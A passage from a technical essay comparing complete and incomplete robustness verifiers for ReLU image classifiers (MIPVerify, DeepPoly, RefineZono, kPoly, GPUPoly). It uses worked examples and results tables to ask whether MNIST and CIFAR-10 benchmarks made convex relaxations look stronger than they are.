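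The encoding is this tight because it uses $l$ and $u$ separately. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, describes MIPVerify as an extension of NSVerify, an earlier mixed-integer verifier that relies on a constant chosen in advance instead of computed bounds. If the encoding used one number $M$ in place of both $u$ and $-l$, the same elimination would give only $y \le (x + M)/2$. For a neuron with a range of −0.5 to 3.5, $M$ has to be at least 3.5, so the relaxation would allow an output of 1.75 when the input is 0. With separate bounds, the limit is 0.4375. Both encodings are exact once $a$ is 0 or 1, but with a single $M$ the solver starts from a much weaker bound and has more to search.

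Tjeng and colleagues note that, even with separate bounds, the encoding is as tight as possible only if nothing is known about $x$ beyond its range. In a network, $x$ is a weighted sum of other variables, and further constraints could use that relationship to tighten the encoding.

MIPVerify also removes wrong classes that cannot outscore the true class anywhere in the ball. For example, if the true class scores at least 2 throughout the ball and a wrong class never scores above 1.5, the solver can ignore that wrong class.

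### Tightening the bounds in stages

MIPVerify must find $l$ and $u$ for every neuron before setting up the main problem. The fastest option is interval arithmetic. Linear programming gives tighter ranges by solving two programs per neuron, one to minimize its input and one to maximize it, with triangles in place of the unstable ReLUs in earlier layers. A third option keeps the 0-or-1 variables and solves a mixed-integer program for each bound. This gives the tightest possible range if it finishes and a valid one if the user stops it early, but it can take exponential time. Tjeng and colleagues used only the first two options in their experiments.

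MIPVerify runs the slower procedure only on neurons that interval arithmetic can't show to be stable. If interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.2 to 9, the neuron is always active, and a better upper bound would change nothing in the encoding. If the range is −0.5 to 3.5, MIPVerify solves a linear program to tighten it. A new lower bound of 0.1 would make the neuron stable and remove its variable, which halves the number of phase combinations. A new lower bound of −0.3 would leave the neuron unstable but shrink the triangle. In the first layer, MIPVerify uses only interval arithmetic, because it is already exact there.

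This progressive tightening can save a lot of computation. The convolutional MNIST network in the tests has 3,136 ReLUs in its first layer, 1,568 in its second and 100 in its third. Computing both bounds by linear programming for every hidden neuron after the first layer would mean solving 3,336 linear programs per image. Tighter bounds shorten the search, but it is hard to know in advance whether they shorten it enough to justify the time spent computing them.

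Tjeng and colleagues measured the value of these steps by removing them one at a time. They tested the convolutional network that Wong and Kolter had trained for ε = 0.1, on which the full verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image. When the verifier ignored the restricted input domain and computed bounds that held for all valid images, not just those in the ball, the average rose to 57.96 seconds, about 16 times as long. An increase of this size is not surprising, because a first-layer neuron whose weights have an L1 norm of 20 can vary over a range of width 20 across all valid images, but over a width of at most 4 in a ball of radius 0.1.

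Much of MIPVerify's speed on this network therefore came from the small ball. But the same test shows that search can compensate for poor bounds. The group set a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, and the average was 57.96 seconds, so at most 4.8% of the images can have timed out. The solver settled the rest even though its bounds did not depend on the image.

With all the steps in place, the solver did not have to branch at all on more than 95% of the test images. Gurobi's own methods for tightening a problem before branching may have helped in some of these cases. Still, Wong and Kolter's bound, which is looser than the full linear program, had already certified 94.18% of the images.

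### The test networks

All the networks in the experiments classify MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Tjeng and colleagues got several from the researchers who had developed the training methods, and trained others with Wong and Kolter's public code. The table lists the MNIST networks tested at radius ε = 0.1, followed by two small networks used only to compare verifiers.

| Network | Training | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
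| Convolutional, three hidden layers | Linear-programming dual | 4,804 |
| Convolutional, three hidden layers | PGD with an L1 penalty | 4,804 |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | PGD with a weak L1 penalty | 400 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | Semidefinite dual | 500 |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | Ordinary loss | 40 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Ordinary loss | 60 |

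The MNIST tests at radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 also used networks trained with the linear-programming dual. Every network in the main results had therefore received adversarial or certified training. The undefended networks appear only in the comparison of verifiers, and the larger of them has 60 ReLUs.

The PGD-trained networks were trained with a kind of penalty that, in Xiao and colleagues' later tests, cut the number of unstable ReLUs by two thirds on its own. The convolutional network in the second row is therefore closer to one prepared for verification than to one produced by plain adversarial training.

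### What the complete verifier added

Tjeng and colleagues found that the convolutional network trained with the linear-programming method has an adversarial error of exactly 4.38% at ε = 0.1. MIPVerify found a counterexample for 438 of the 10,000 test images and proved the other 9,562 robust. According to the paper, no one had determined this number exactly for an MNIST classifier before. The result is exact for the network as a mathematical function, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that such guarantees can fail for the deployed network, where the order and precision of the arithmetic affect the output.

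Wong and Kolter had already narrowed the adversarial error to between 4.11%, the error under their PGD attack, and 5.82%, the share their relaxation could not certify. That left 171 images undecided. MIPVerify proved 144 of them robust and found counterexamples for the other 27. This improvement might matter to a researcher comparing two defenses, but the experiment is a narrow test of verifiers because the relaxation had already certified 98.5% of the images that are robust.

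The 27 extra counterexamples matter for benchmarks that rely on attacks to find counterexamples, since PGD missed about 6% of the images that have one. To study such misses, Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD once per image, from a random starting point, on four networks trained with the linear-programming dual for different radii. PGD did very well on images with a counterexample nearby, but its success rate fell sharply when the nearest counterexample was almost as far away as the training radius. They note that someone could exploit this by training a network whose counterexamples mostly lie just inside the ball, so that it looks robust under PGD but isn't.

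The bounds were much looser for the network from semidefinite training. MIPVerify found counterexamples for 14.36% of the images and could not rule them out for another 16.45%, so the adversarial error lies between 14.36% and 30.81%. The upper limit improves on the 35% that Raghunathan and colleagues had guaranteed with the bound they used in training. However, their later semidefinite relaxation left only 20% uncertified on what appears to be the same network, although they tested it on 1,000 images instead of 10,000. An incomplete verifier with a tight relaxation thus certified a larger share of images than a complete one with a time limit. It took about 25 minutes per image, compared with an average of about 5 for MIPVerify, on different hardware.

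Tjeng and colleagues also report verifying networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any earlier complete verifier had handled. The largest, a residual network for CIFAR-10, has 107,496 ReLUs and misclassifies 72.93% of the test images even without perturbation. According to *Single Image* in MIPVerify's documentation, a misclassified image is its own counterexample, so the verifier can skip the relatively computationally demanding step of building a model for it. At most 27.07% of the images can therefore require a proof. The network's training constrained it so heavily that it hardly works as a classifier, so the size record gives little idea of how MIPVerify would perform on an accurate network of that size.

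Across both datasets and all the robust training methods, MIPVerify certified more images than the best earlier verifier and found more counterexamples than PGD. This is the paper's strongest evidence against the view that these benchmarks simply favored incomplete verifiers. But the complete verifier's lead was small where a relaxation could prove nearly everything.

### Unstable neurons and running time

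The number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of MIPVerify's running time, as three of the networks at ε = 0.1 show. The counts of unstable neurons are averages over the test images.

| Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Share unstable | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming dual | 4,804 | 121 | 2.5% | 3.52 s |
| PGD with an L1 penalty | 4,804 | 546 | 11.4% | 135.74 s |
| Semidefinite dual | 500 | 298 | 59.6% | 312.4 s |

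The first two networks give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. The PGD-trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes about 39 times as long to verify. The paper's text overstates this as a difference of two orders of magnitude. The time limit may hide some of the difference, since a query that would have run for hours counts as 1,200 seconds.

The increase is still far below the worst case. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on this encoding, describes MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs. If each one doubled the time, 425 more would multiply it by about $10^{128}$. In practice, the relaxation settles many queries at the start and eliminates most of the search in others.

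The number of unstable neurons alone doesn't explain how long the network from semidefinite training takes to verify. It has little more than half as many as the PGD-trained network but takes more than twice as long. Even that is an underestimate, because the 16.45% of images that timed out contribute about 197 of the 312 seconds, and it is unknown how much longer they would have taken to finish. The share of neurons that are unstable does rank the three networks correctly by verification time, but I would not conclude much from only three networks that also differ in depth and layer type.

 

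The times are probably long because the network contains many tiny weights. Tjeng and colleagues tested this by setting the smallest weights to zero and scaling up the others to keep each layer's L1 norm the same.

| Weights set to zero (hidden layer, output layer) | Ordinary error | Adversarial error | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18% | 14.36% to 30.81% | 312.4 s | 16.45% |
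| 50%, 25% | 4.22% | 14.60% to 25.25% | 196.0 s | 10.65% |
| 80%, 25% | 4.22% | 15.03% to 18.26% | 69.7 s | 3.23% |
| 90%, 25% | 4.93% | 17.97% to 18.76% | 22.2 s | 0.79% |

With 80% of the hidden layer's weights removed, certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, while MIPVerify found slightly more counterexamples. The network had become easier to verify, but these results give no evidence that it had become more robust. Because the L1 norm was unchanged, the first-layer ranges were on average about as wide as before, so narrower ranges are probably not the main explanation. The paper suggests two others: the optimization problem is smaller, and the solver has fewer numerical difficulties when the coefficients differ less in size.

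Training can also tailor a network to the exact radius of the benchmark. Tjeng and colleagues varied ε between 0.09 and 0.11 and counted the unstable neurons at each value in three networks trained by different methods. The number rose abruptly above ε = 0.102 in the convolutional network from linear-programming training, which was optimized for ε = 0.1. The semidefinite-trained network and the smaller PGD-trained one showed no such rise. The 3.52-second average therefore comes from queries at a radius that closely matches the one used in training, and a slightly larger radius would have given the verifier a harder problem.

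### Undefended networks

The two small undefended networks give a better view of what relaxations miss. Here the task was to find the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest ε at which some image in the ball receives a chosen wrong label. An incomplete verifier can only give a lower bound on this distance, while a complete one can determine it. Tjeng and colleagues reused the networks, images and target classes from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, which reports these averages for L-infinity perturbations:

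| Network | Fast-Lin | Best linear-programming bound | Exact distance | Closest counterexample from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 20 ReLUs | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| Three layers of 20 ReLUs | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

The best relaxation certified 41% of the true distance on the first network and 36% on the second. The attack came much closer, overestimating it by 4% and 19%. Fast-Lin's bounds were nearly as good as those from linear programming, so Fast-Lin would have looked almost optimal in a benchmark that compared only incomplete verifiers. An exact method was needed to show that both certified less than half of the true distance, even on networks with at most 60 ReLUs.

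These percentages measure distance, so they are not directly comparable with the 98.5% of robust images that Wong and Kolter's bound certified on their own network. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the relaxation looked so strong there because of certified training rather than the MNIST images.

The exact distances in the table come from Reluplex. MIPVerify solved the same task two to three orders of magnitude faster, running on a single thread as in the earlier tests. The Reluplex timings come from another machine, but hardware is unlikely to explain a factor of 100 or more. Both verifiers are complete and neither network had been trained to suit a relaxation, so MIPVerify's advantage here must come from the method. On the image benchmarks, tight bounds helped both verifiers that search, such as MIPVerify, and verifiers that do not.

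Searches on undefended networks could still take a very long time. In an early version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues looked for the smallest total change to an image's pixels that would produce each of the nine wrong labels. They let each pixel take any value between 0 and 1, rather than limiting it to a small range around its original value. On a network with three hidden layers, the median time was 1,116 seconds and the longest search took almost 11 hours. When they allowed only blurring, defined by a 5-by-5 grid of numbers, the median fell to 4.90 seconds. They attribute this to having fewer free parameters, 24 instead of 784, and above all to tighter bounds on each pixel, since a blurred pixel can be no brighter than the brightest pixel around it.

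## The DeepPoly experiments

The two undefended networks in the MIPVerify tests had at most 60 ReLUs. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), Singh, Gehr and colleagues tested DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, on undefended networks with thousands of ReLUs, as well as on networks from adversarial and certified training. They tested one architecture with all three kinds of training, which helps separate the effect of DeepPoly's relaxation from the effect of the training.

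### Two linear bounds per neuron

For each neuron, DeepPoly keeps a numerical range from $l$ to $u$ and two linear functions of earlier neurons that bound its value from below and above. Weighted sums and stable ReLUs are linear, so each can serve as its own lower and upper bound without losing precision.

For an unstable ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$, the upper function is the upper edge of Ehlers's triangle. The triangle has two lower edges, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, and DeepPoly keeps only one of them. If it kept both, a neuron that adds up $p$ unstable outputs with positive weights would have $2^p$ possible lower bounds, one for each combination of edges. Dropping an edge leaves a larger triangle, with area

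$$\frac{u(u-l)}{2}\ \text{ for } y \ge 0, \qquad \frac{-l(u-l)}{2}\ \text{ for } y \ge x.$$

DeepPoly chooses the lower bound that gives the smaller area, which is $y \ge 0$ if $u \le -l$ and $y \ge x$ otherwise. For a neuron with a range of −0.5 to 3.5, the areas are 7 and 1, so it uses $y \ge x$. Ehlers's triangle is only slightly smaller, with an area of 0.875. The worst case is a range symmetric around zero, where DeepPoly's area is twice that of Ehlers's triangle.

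DeepZ, an earlier verifier from the same group, encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram whose area is always exactly twice that of Ehlers's triangle, or 1.75 in the example. DeepPoly's area is therefore never larger than DeepZ's, but neither shape contains the other. At an input of −0.5, DeepPoly allows outputs down to −0.5 and DeepZ only down to −0.4375, while at 3.5 DeepPoly is exact and DeepZ allows outputs down to 3.0625. A smaller area at each neuron makes a tighter final bound likely but does not guarantee it.

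### Substituting back to the inputs

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1:

$$x_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad x_4 = x_1 - x_2, \quad x_5 = \max(x_3, 0), \quad x_6 = \max(x_4, 0),$$
$$x_7 = x_5 + x_6, \quad x_8 = x_5 - x_6, \quad x_9 = \max(x_7, 0), \quad x_{10} = \max(x_8, 0),$$
$$x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1, \quad x_{12} = x_{10}.$$

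The two outputs are $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$, and the property to prove is that $x_{11}$ is always the larger.

Both $x_3$ and $x_4$ range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable. The two areas are equal, and in a tie DeepPoly uses $y \ge 0$:

$$0 \le x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1, \qquad 0 \le x_6 \le 0.5\,x_4 + 1.$$

Each of these outputs can be at most 2, so interval arithmetic would give $x_7 \le 4$. DeepPoly instead substitutes the linear functions and continues back to the inputs:

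$$x_7 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 0.5\,x_4 + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The bound improves because $x_2$ enters $x_3$ and $x_4$ with opposite signs and cancels. It is still loose, since the true maximum is 2.

The lower bound on $x_7$ is 0, so its ReLU is stable and $x_9 = x_7$. The range of $x_8$ is −2 to 2, so the last ReLU is unstable. By the same kind of substitution, DeepPoly finds that $x_{11}$ lies between 1 and 5.5 and $x_{12}$ between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, and on their own they only show that $x_{11} - x_{12} \ge -1$. DeepPoly therefore treats the difference as one more neuron and substitutes in that:

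$$x_{11} - x_{12} = (x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1 \ge 1.$$

This proves the property. The unstable neuron $x_{10}$ raises both outputs by the same amount, so its loose relaxation does not affect the result.

### The test set

Singh and colleagues used the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their percentages are shares of the images that the network classified correctly, so they are higher than certified accuracy would be. One percentage point corresponds to about one image.

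The two smaller fully connected architectures come from the AI2 paper, the largest from the Fast-Lin paper, and the convolutional ones from the DiffAI paper. The table also gives each radius as a number of steps between neighboring 8-bit pixel values.

| Network | Hidden units | Training | Radii | In 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three fully connected | 610; 1,810; 4,106 | Undefended | 0.005 to 0.03 | 1.3 to 7.7 |
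| MNIST, sigmoid and tanh | 3,010 each | PGD | 0.005 to 0.03 | 1.3 to 7.7 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | Undefended, PGD, DiffAI | 0.02 to 0.12 | 5 to 31 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.1 to 0.3 | 26 to 77 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | DiffAI | 0.1 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, three fully connected | 610; 1,810; 7,178 | Undefended | 0.0002 to 0.0012 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | Undefended, PGD, DiffAI | 0.002 to 0.012 | 0.5 to 3 |
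| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | DiffAI | 0.006 and 0.008 | 1.5 and 2 |

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ, which are all incomplete verifiers. They did not run a complete verifier, and write that such tools cannot handle more than a few hundred hidden units. They cite an early version of the MIPVerify paper. Later results from that paper, on robustly trained networks with 4,804 ReLUs, suggest that MIPVerify could have handled at least some of the ConvSmall queries.

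### Results by training method

On the smallest MNIST network, DeepPoly was the fastest and most precise of the four tools. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same properties as each other, and AI2 proved far fewer. Singh and colleagues then compared DeepPoly only with DeepZ.

DeepPoly clearly outperformed DeepZ on undefended networks. At ε = 0.01, it proved 69% of the properties on the MNIST network with 1,810 units and 79% on the one with 4,106, while DeepZ proved 46% and 58%. On the three fully connected CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.001, DeepPoly proved 65%, 53% and 84%, and DeepZ proved 42%, 33% and 64%. DeepPoly was also several times faster on all five networks. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in two of the MNIST networks and found fewer with DeepPoly at every radius, because tighter bounds in one layer left fewer neurons to relax in the next.

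The largest differences between DeepPoly and DeepZ were on two PGD-trained networks with smooth activation functions. At ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% of the properties on the tanh network and DeepZ proved 1%. On the sigmoid network at ε = 0.03, the figures were 80% and 23%. These results are weak evidence of how the tools compare on ReLU networks, because both use different relaxations for smooth functions than for ReLU.

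The two tools were much closer on the large DiffAI-trained networks. On ConvSuper at ε = 0.1, both proved 97%, but DeepZ took 133 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 400. On the MNIST version of ConvBig, both again proved 97% at 0.1. DeepZ was slightly ahead at 0.2, with 79% against 78%, and DeepPoly was ahead at 0.3, with 43% against 37%. A benchmark that used only a radius of 0.1 would have made DeepZ look like the better tool, because it proved just as much in less time.

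Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly is "always more precise" than the other tools, but their results contain exceptions. Besides the ConvBig result at 0.2, DeepZ proved slightly more than DeepPoly on the DiffAI-trained ConvSmall networks, at radii up to 0.10 for MNIST and at 0.008 for CIFAR-10. At 0.12 on MNIST, DeepPoly was well ahead, with 70% against 53%. All the exceptions are on DiffAI-trained networks. This may be because DiffAI trains with zonotopes, the family of shapes that includes DeepZ's parallelograms, but Singh and colleagues do not test this explanation.

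ConvSmall is the best test of how much training matters, since the architecture stays the same. Both tools proved more on its PGD-trained and DiffAI-trained versions than on the undefended one, and most on the DiffAI-trained version. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up paper that reuses the undefended network, reports that DeepZ proved 7% and DeepPoly 13% on it at ε = 0.12. At the same radius, DiffAI training raised DeepPoly's score from 13% to 70%, while switching from DeepZ to DeepPoly on the undefended network raised the score by only six points.

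Part of the 57-point increase must be due to greater robustness, but the undefended network was also much more robust than DeepPoly could show. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published its verifiers and networks in a software collection, *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks* (ERAN), which lists results for a later verifier, PRIMA, on an undefended ConvSmall at the same radius. The network classified 980 of the first 1,000 test images correctly, and PRIMA proved 598 of those robust, or 61%. If this is the same network, as the name and size suggest, most of the images DeepPoly failed to verify were in fact robust.

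### The choice of radii

The largest radius for the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks is 0.0012, less than a third of the difference between consecutive 8-bit pixel values (1/255, or about 0.0039). This comparison uses a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues describe pixels as usually having that range, and ERAN uses it too. For a radius of 2/255, one of ERAN's example commands sets ε to 0.00784 and enters the normalization constants separately.

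The original is the only image in a ball that small that can be stored with 8 bits per color value, so the proofs don't rule out any attack that uses an ordinary image file. They can still show which verifier has tighter bounds, but a score of 84% at ε = 0.001 is not a practical safety result.

Singh and colleagues explain only that they chose smaller radii for CIFAR-10 because those networks are less robust. In the follow-up paper, they give more explicit rules. For one small MNIST network, with three layers of 50 neurons, they chose a radius at which DeepZ certified fewer than 40% of the images. Complete verifiers proved 85% of the images robust at that radius, so DeepZ certified less than half of the robust images. For the other image networks, they chose a radius at which complete verification with their own tool became infeasible.

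Choosing radii where tools differ makes sense for a ranking, because every tool proves nearly everything at very small radii and nothing at very large ones. But the size of a lead then depends on the radius chosen, and a radius picked because DeepZ does badly there will make any improvement on DeepZ look large. Picking radii at which complete verification is infeasible also guarantees that an incomplete method will come out ahead. The original DeepPoly paper partly avoids this problem by plotting results for several radii, so readers can see that the order of DeepZ and DeepPoly changes with the radius on ConvSmall.

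DeepPoly also proved one property that involves a much more visible change. Each pixel of a handwritten 3 could change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the resulting images was far too loose, so Singh and colleagues split the angle into 220 half-degree intervals and computed a tight box for each. The proof took about eight minutes. Splitting the input was practical even for a 784-pixel image because only one angle had to be divided.

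### RefineZono and RefinePoly

The follow-up paper introduced RefineZono, which starts from DeepZ's bounds and tightens selected neurons with linear or mixed-integer programming. The paper reuses several of the DeepPoly networks and adds others. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each tool certified. A name like 9×200 means nine layers of 200 neurons.

| Network | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
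|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | Undefended | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% |
| MNIST 9×100 | Undefended | 0.02 | 28% | 44% | 59% |
| MNIST 6×200 | Undefended | 0.015 | 13% | 32% | 39% |
| MNIST 9×200 | Undefended | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | Undefended | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | Undefended | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% |
| MNIST 5×100 | DiffAI | 0.07 | 38% | 53% | 53% |
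| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% |
| MNIST ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.03 | 17% | 21% | 21% |

RefineZono proved robustness on 7 to 20 percentage points more images than DeepPoly on five of the six undefended networks. On the four DiffAI-trained networks, it gained two points on ConvBig and nothing on the others. The extra solver work therefore helped almost only where training had not already made the bounds tight. ConvSuper is a weak test, though, because DeepZ already certified nearly every image, and a larger radius would have taken too long to verify.

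Running times depended on training as well. RefineZono took 193 seconds per image on the DiffAI-trained ConvBig and 748 seconds on the undefended ConvSmall, which has about a tenth as many neurons and was tested at a smaller radius. Singh and colleagues explain that robustly trained networks have fewer neurons to refine and that the solver can handle those neurons more easily.

Undefended networks were also hard for complete verifiers. On the 9×200 network, computing bounds by linear programming, as MIPVerify does, took more than 20 minutes per image before the main search began. Singh and colleagues report that this approach did not finish within several days on images that RefineZono verified in 14 minutes. Testing on undefended networks therefore does not automatically favor complete verifiers over relaxations, and at this size both kinds of verifier left most queries unresolved.

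The group also tested RefineZono on ACAS Xu. They divided the input region of property 9 into 6,300 boxes and proved the property for all of them in 227 seconds, which they report was more than four times faster than Neurify. Average times later listed for ERAN ranged from 1.1 to 111 seconds across the ten ACAS Xu properties. A verifier built around a convex relaxation could therefore do well on control networks, as long as it could also split the query or search.

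RefinePoly, also called kPoly, tightens DeepPoly by relaxing several neurons together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, use an example whose first layer is the same as in the DeepPoly example. Considering $x_5$ and $x_6$ jointly adds the constraint

$$2x_5 + 2x_6 - x_3 - x_4 \le 2.$$

In the DeepPoly example, this would give $x_5 + x_6 \le x_1 + 1$, so the upper bound on $x_7$ would fall from 3 to 2, the true maximum. Separate triangles cannot express this constraint because it depends on how $x_3$ and $x_4$ vary together.

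On the 9×200 network, relaxing three neurons jointly reduced the volume of the box around the outputs from about $4.5 \cdot 10^{14}$ to $3 \cdot 10^5$. The box has ten dimensions, so the score ranges became about eight times narrower on average. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that kPoly certified 506 images on this network and RefineZono certified 316. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint relaxation cannot give exact answers for all ReLU networks unless the verifier also splits the input region or adds neurons to the network.

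The reviewers of the kPoly paper noticed how much its results depended on undefended networks. According to the published summary of the reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), the gain on ConvBig, the only robust MNIST model, was marginal, so the importance of the better relaxation for robust models was hard to judge. This criticism assumes that robust models are the ones worth verifying, which is reasonable when someone wants to deploy a defense, but the undefended networks were more informative for comparing verifiers.

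### The ERAN collection

ERAN made these networks easy to reuse. It includes dozens of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, lists the training method of each, and supplies the first 100 test images of both datasets. Its results for PRIMA, which combines joint relaxations with some mixed-integer programming, cover the first 1,000 test images. In the table, "possibly robust" is ERAN's upper bound on how many correctly classified images are robust.

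| Network | Training | ε | Possibly robust | Certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | Undefended | 0.026 | 842 | 510 | 61% |
| MNIST 9×100 | Undefended | 0.026 | 820 | 428 | 52% |
| MNIST 6×200 | Undefended | 0.015 | 901 | 690 | 77% |
| MNIST 9×200 | Undefended | 0.015 | 911 | 624 | 68% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | Undefended | 0.12 | 746 | 598 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | PGD | 2/255 | 482 | 446 | 93% |
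| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 613 | 483 | 79% |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 804 | 775 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | "Wong" | 8/255 | 253 | 249 | 98% |

The label "Wong" presumably refers to training with the linear-programming dual. PRIMA left at most 4% of the possibly robust images unproven on the two networks from certified training. On the undefended networks it left 20% to 48% unproven, so a better verifier could still show an advantage there. On the two PGD-trained networks, it left 7% unproven for ConvSmall but 21% for ConvBig, which is within the range of the undefended networks. It also left 40 of 83 possibly robust images unproven on CNN-B, another network whose label suggests adversarial training. The radii and architectures differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison of training methods.

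Two papers can use the same name for different networks. In its original paper, DeepPoly proved robustness for 43% of images on the DiffAI-trained MNIST ConvBig at ε = 0.3. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2020) reports 91% for a DiffAI-trained MNIST ConvBig at the same radius, using a verifier with the same precision. The difference is too large to come from the choice of test images, so the two networks were probably trained differently. The GPU paper also lists ConvSuper as undefended, while the DeepPoly paper and ERAN list it as DiffAI-trained.

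### GPUPoly

Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly, a verifier that runs DeepPoly's analysis on a graphics card, and compared it with CROWN-IBP, which bounds the hidden layers with intervals. Each row gives the number of images certified out of the correctly classified images in the full 10,000-image test set.

| Network | Training | ε | Classified correctly | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
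| MNIST 6×500 | Undefended | 8/255 | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | Undefended | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | Undefended | 1/500 | 5,607 | 0 | 4,519 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,599 | 1,654 | 2,650 |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.2 | CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.4 | CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |
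| CIFAR-10 IBP_large_8_255 | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

CROWN-IBP certified nothing on the undefended networks, where GPUPoly certified thousands of images. On two of the networks trained with CROWN-IBP, the numbers of images the two verifiers certified differed by at most ten. The exception was IBP_large_0.2, which, if the number in its name is the training radius, was tested beyond the radius for which training had made the intervals tight. These results are strong evidence that certified training can make a loose relaxation look nearly as good as a tighter one.

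Training also affects GPUPoly's speed. DeepPoly's slowest step is substituting back to the inputs, which it does for every neuron that feeds a ReLU. GPUPoly first runs interval arithmetic and skips this step for any neuron that the intervals already show to be stable, much as MIPVerify skips its linear programs. In the worst case, GPUPoly cannot skip the step for any neuron.

In timings on 500 images, GPUPoly was about 900 to 1,900 times faster than DeepPoly running on a CPU for the undefended networks, and 22,000 to 68,000 times faster for the DiffAI-trained ones. Convolutional layers alone cannot explain the difference, because GPUPoly was only about 1,000 times faster on the undefended ConvSuper. It took 266 milliseconds per image on that network and 0.5 milliseconds on the DiffAI-trained MNIST ConvBig, which has more than half as many neurons.

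A poster on the same work by Serre, Müller and colleagues reports that GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks, the only exception it lists. "DeepPoly" here probably means DeepPoly's analysis without the shortcut on the same hardware, since the graphics card should speed up the calculation in any case. The PGD-trained networks in the GPUPoly tests are residual networks with 12 and 18 layers. Depth may add to the problem, because interval ranges widen from layer to layer, but the tests also include DiffAI-trained versions of the same two architectures, which the poster does not list as exceptions. The likelier explanation is that adversarial training leaves the intervals too wide to show that many neurons are stable. The undefended networks in these tests have only six layers, so the results do not show whether PGD-trained networks are worse than undefended ones in this respect.

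## Whether the networks or the algorithms explain the success of relaxations

On most of the networks trained with CROWN-IBP, GPUPoly certified hardly more images than a verifier with much looser bounds. Results like this support the broader claim that MNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks made relaxations look better than they are. The claim seems to hold because relaxations are exact on stable neurons, a small ball around an image leaves few neurons unstable, and adversarial and certified training leave even fewer.

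### The premises and a missing step

The number of neurons that a small ball leaves unstable depends heavily on the network and the radius. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the share of unstable ReLUs ranged from 2.5% to 59.6% across three of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested. Researchers choose the radius, and for undefended CIFAR-10 networks they sometimes chose one smaller than a single step between pixel values. The share of unstable ReLUs matters less than the number that a verifier has to split. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need splitting, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting.

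The premise about training has better evidence. Training with the linear-programming dual and training with an added loss term for ReLU stability both left far fewer neurons unstable. Semidefinite training is an exception, because it makes its own bound tight but leaves most neurons unstable.

When every neuron is stable, the triangle relaxation is exact, and so are methods that keep linear formulas, such as DeepPoly. Interval arithmetic can still lose precision in that case if two neurons depend on the same inputs, as in ReluVal's example with a distance and an angle, where both hidden neurons are always active. Certified training can also reduce this error by shrinking the ranges.

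Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that stable neurons help relaxations more than they help search. Stable neurons help a complete verifier too, because they leave it fewer cases to consider. A query with no unstable neurons is a linear program that both kinds of verifier can solve, while both may fail on a large network with thousands of unstable neurons. A complete verifier can prove much more than a relaxation only between these extremes. A benchmark with very few unstable neurons would therefore not show this advantage, and the relaxation would do better only on running time.

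### How much the best single-neuron relaxation misses

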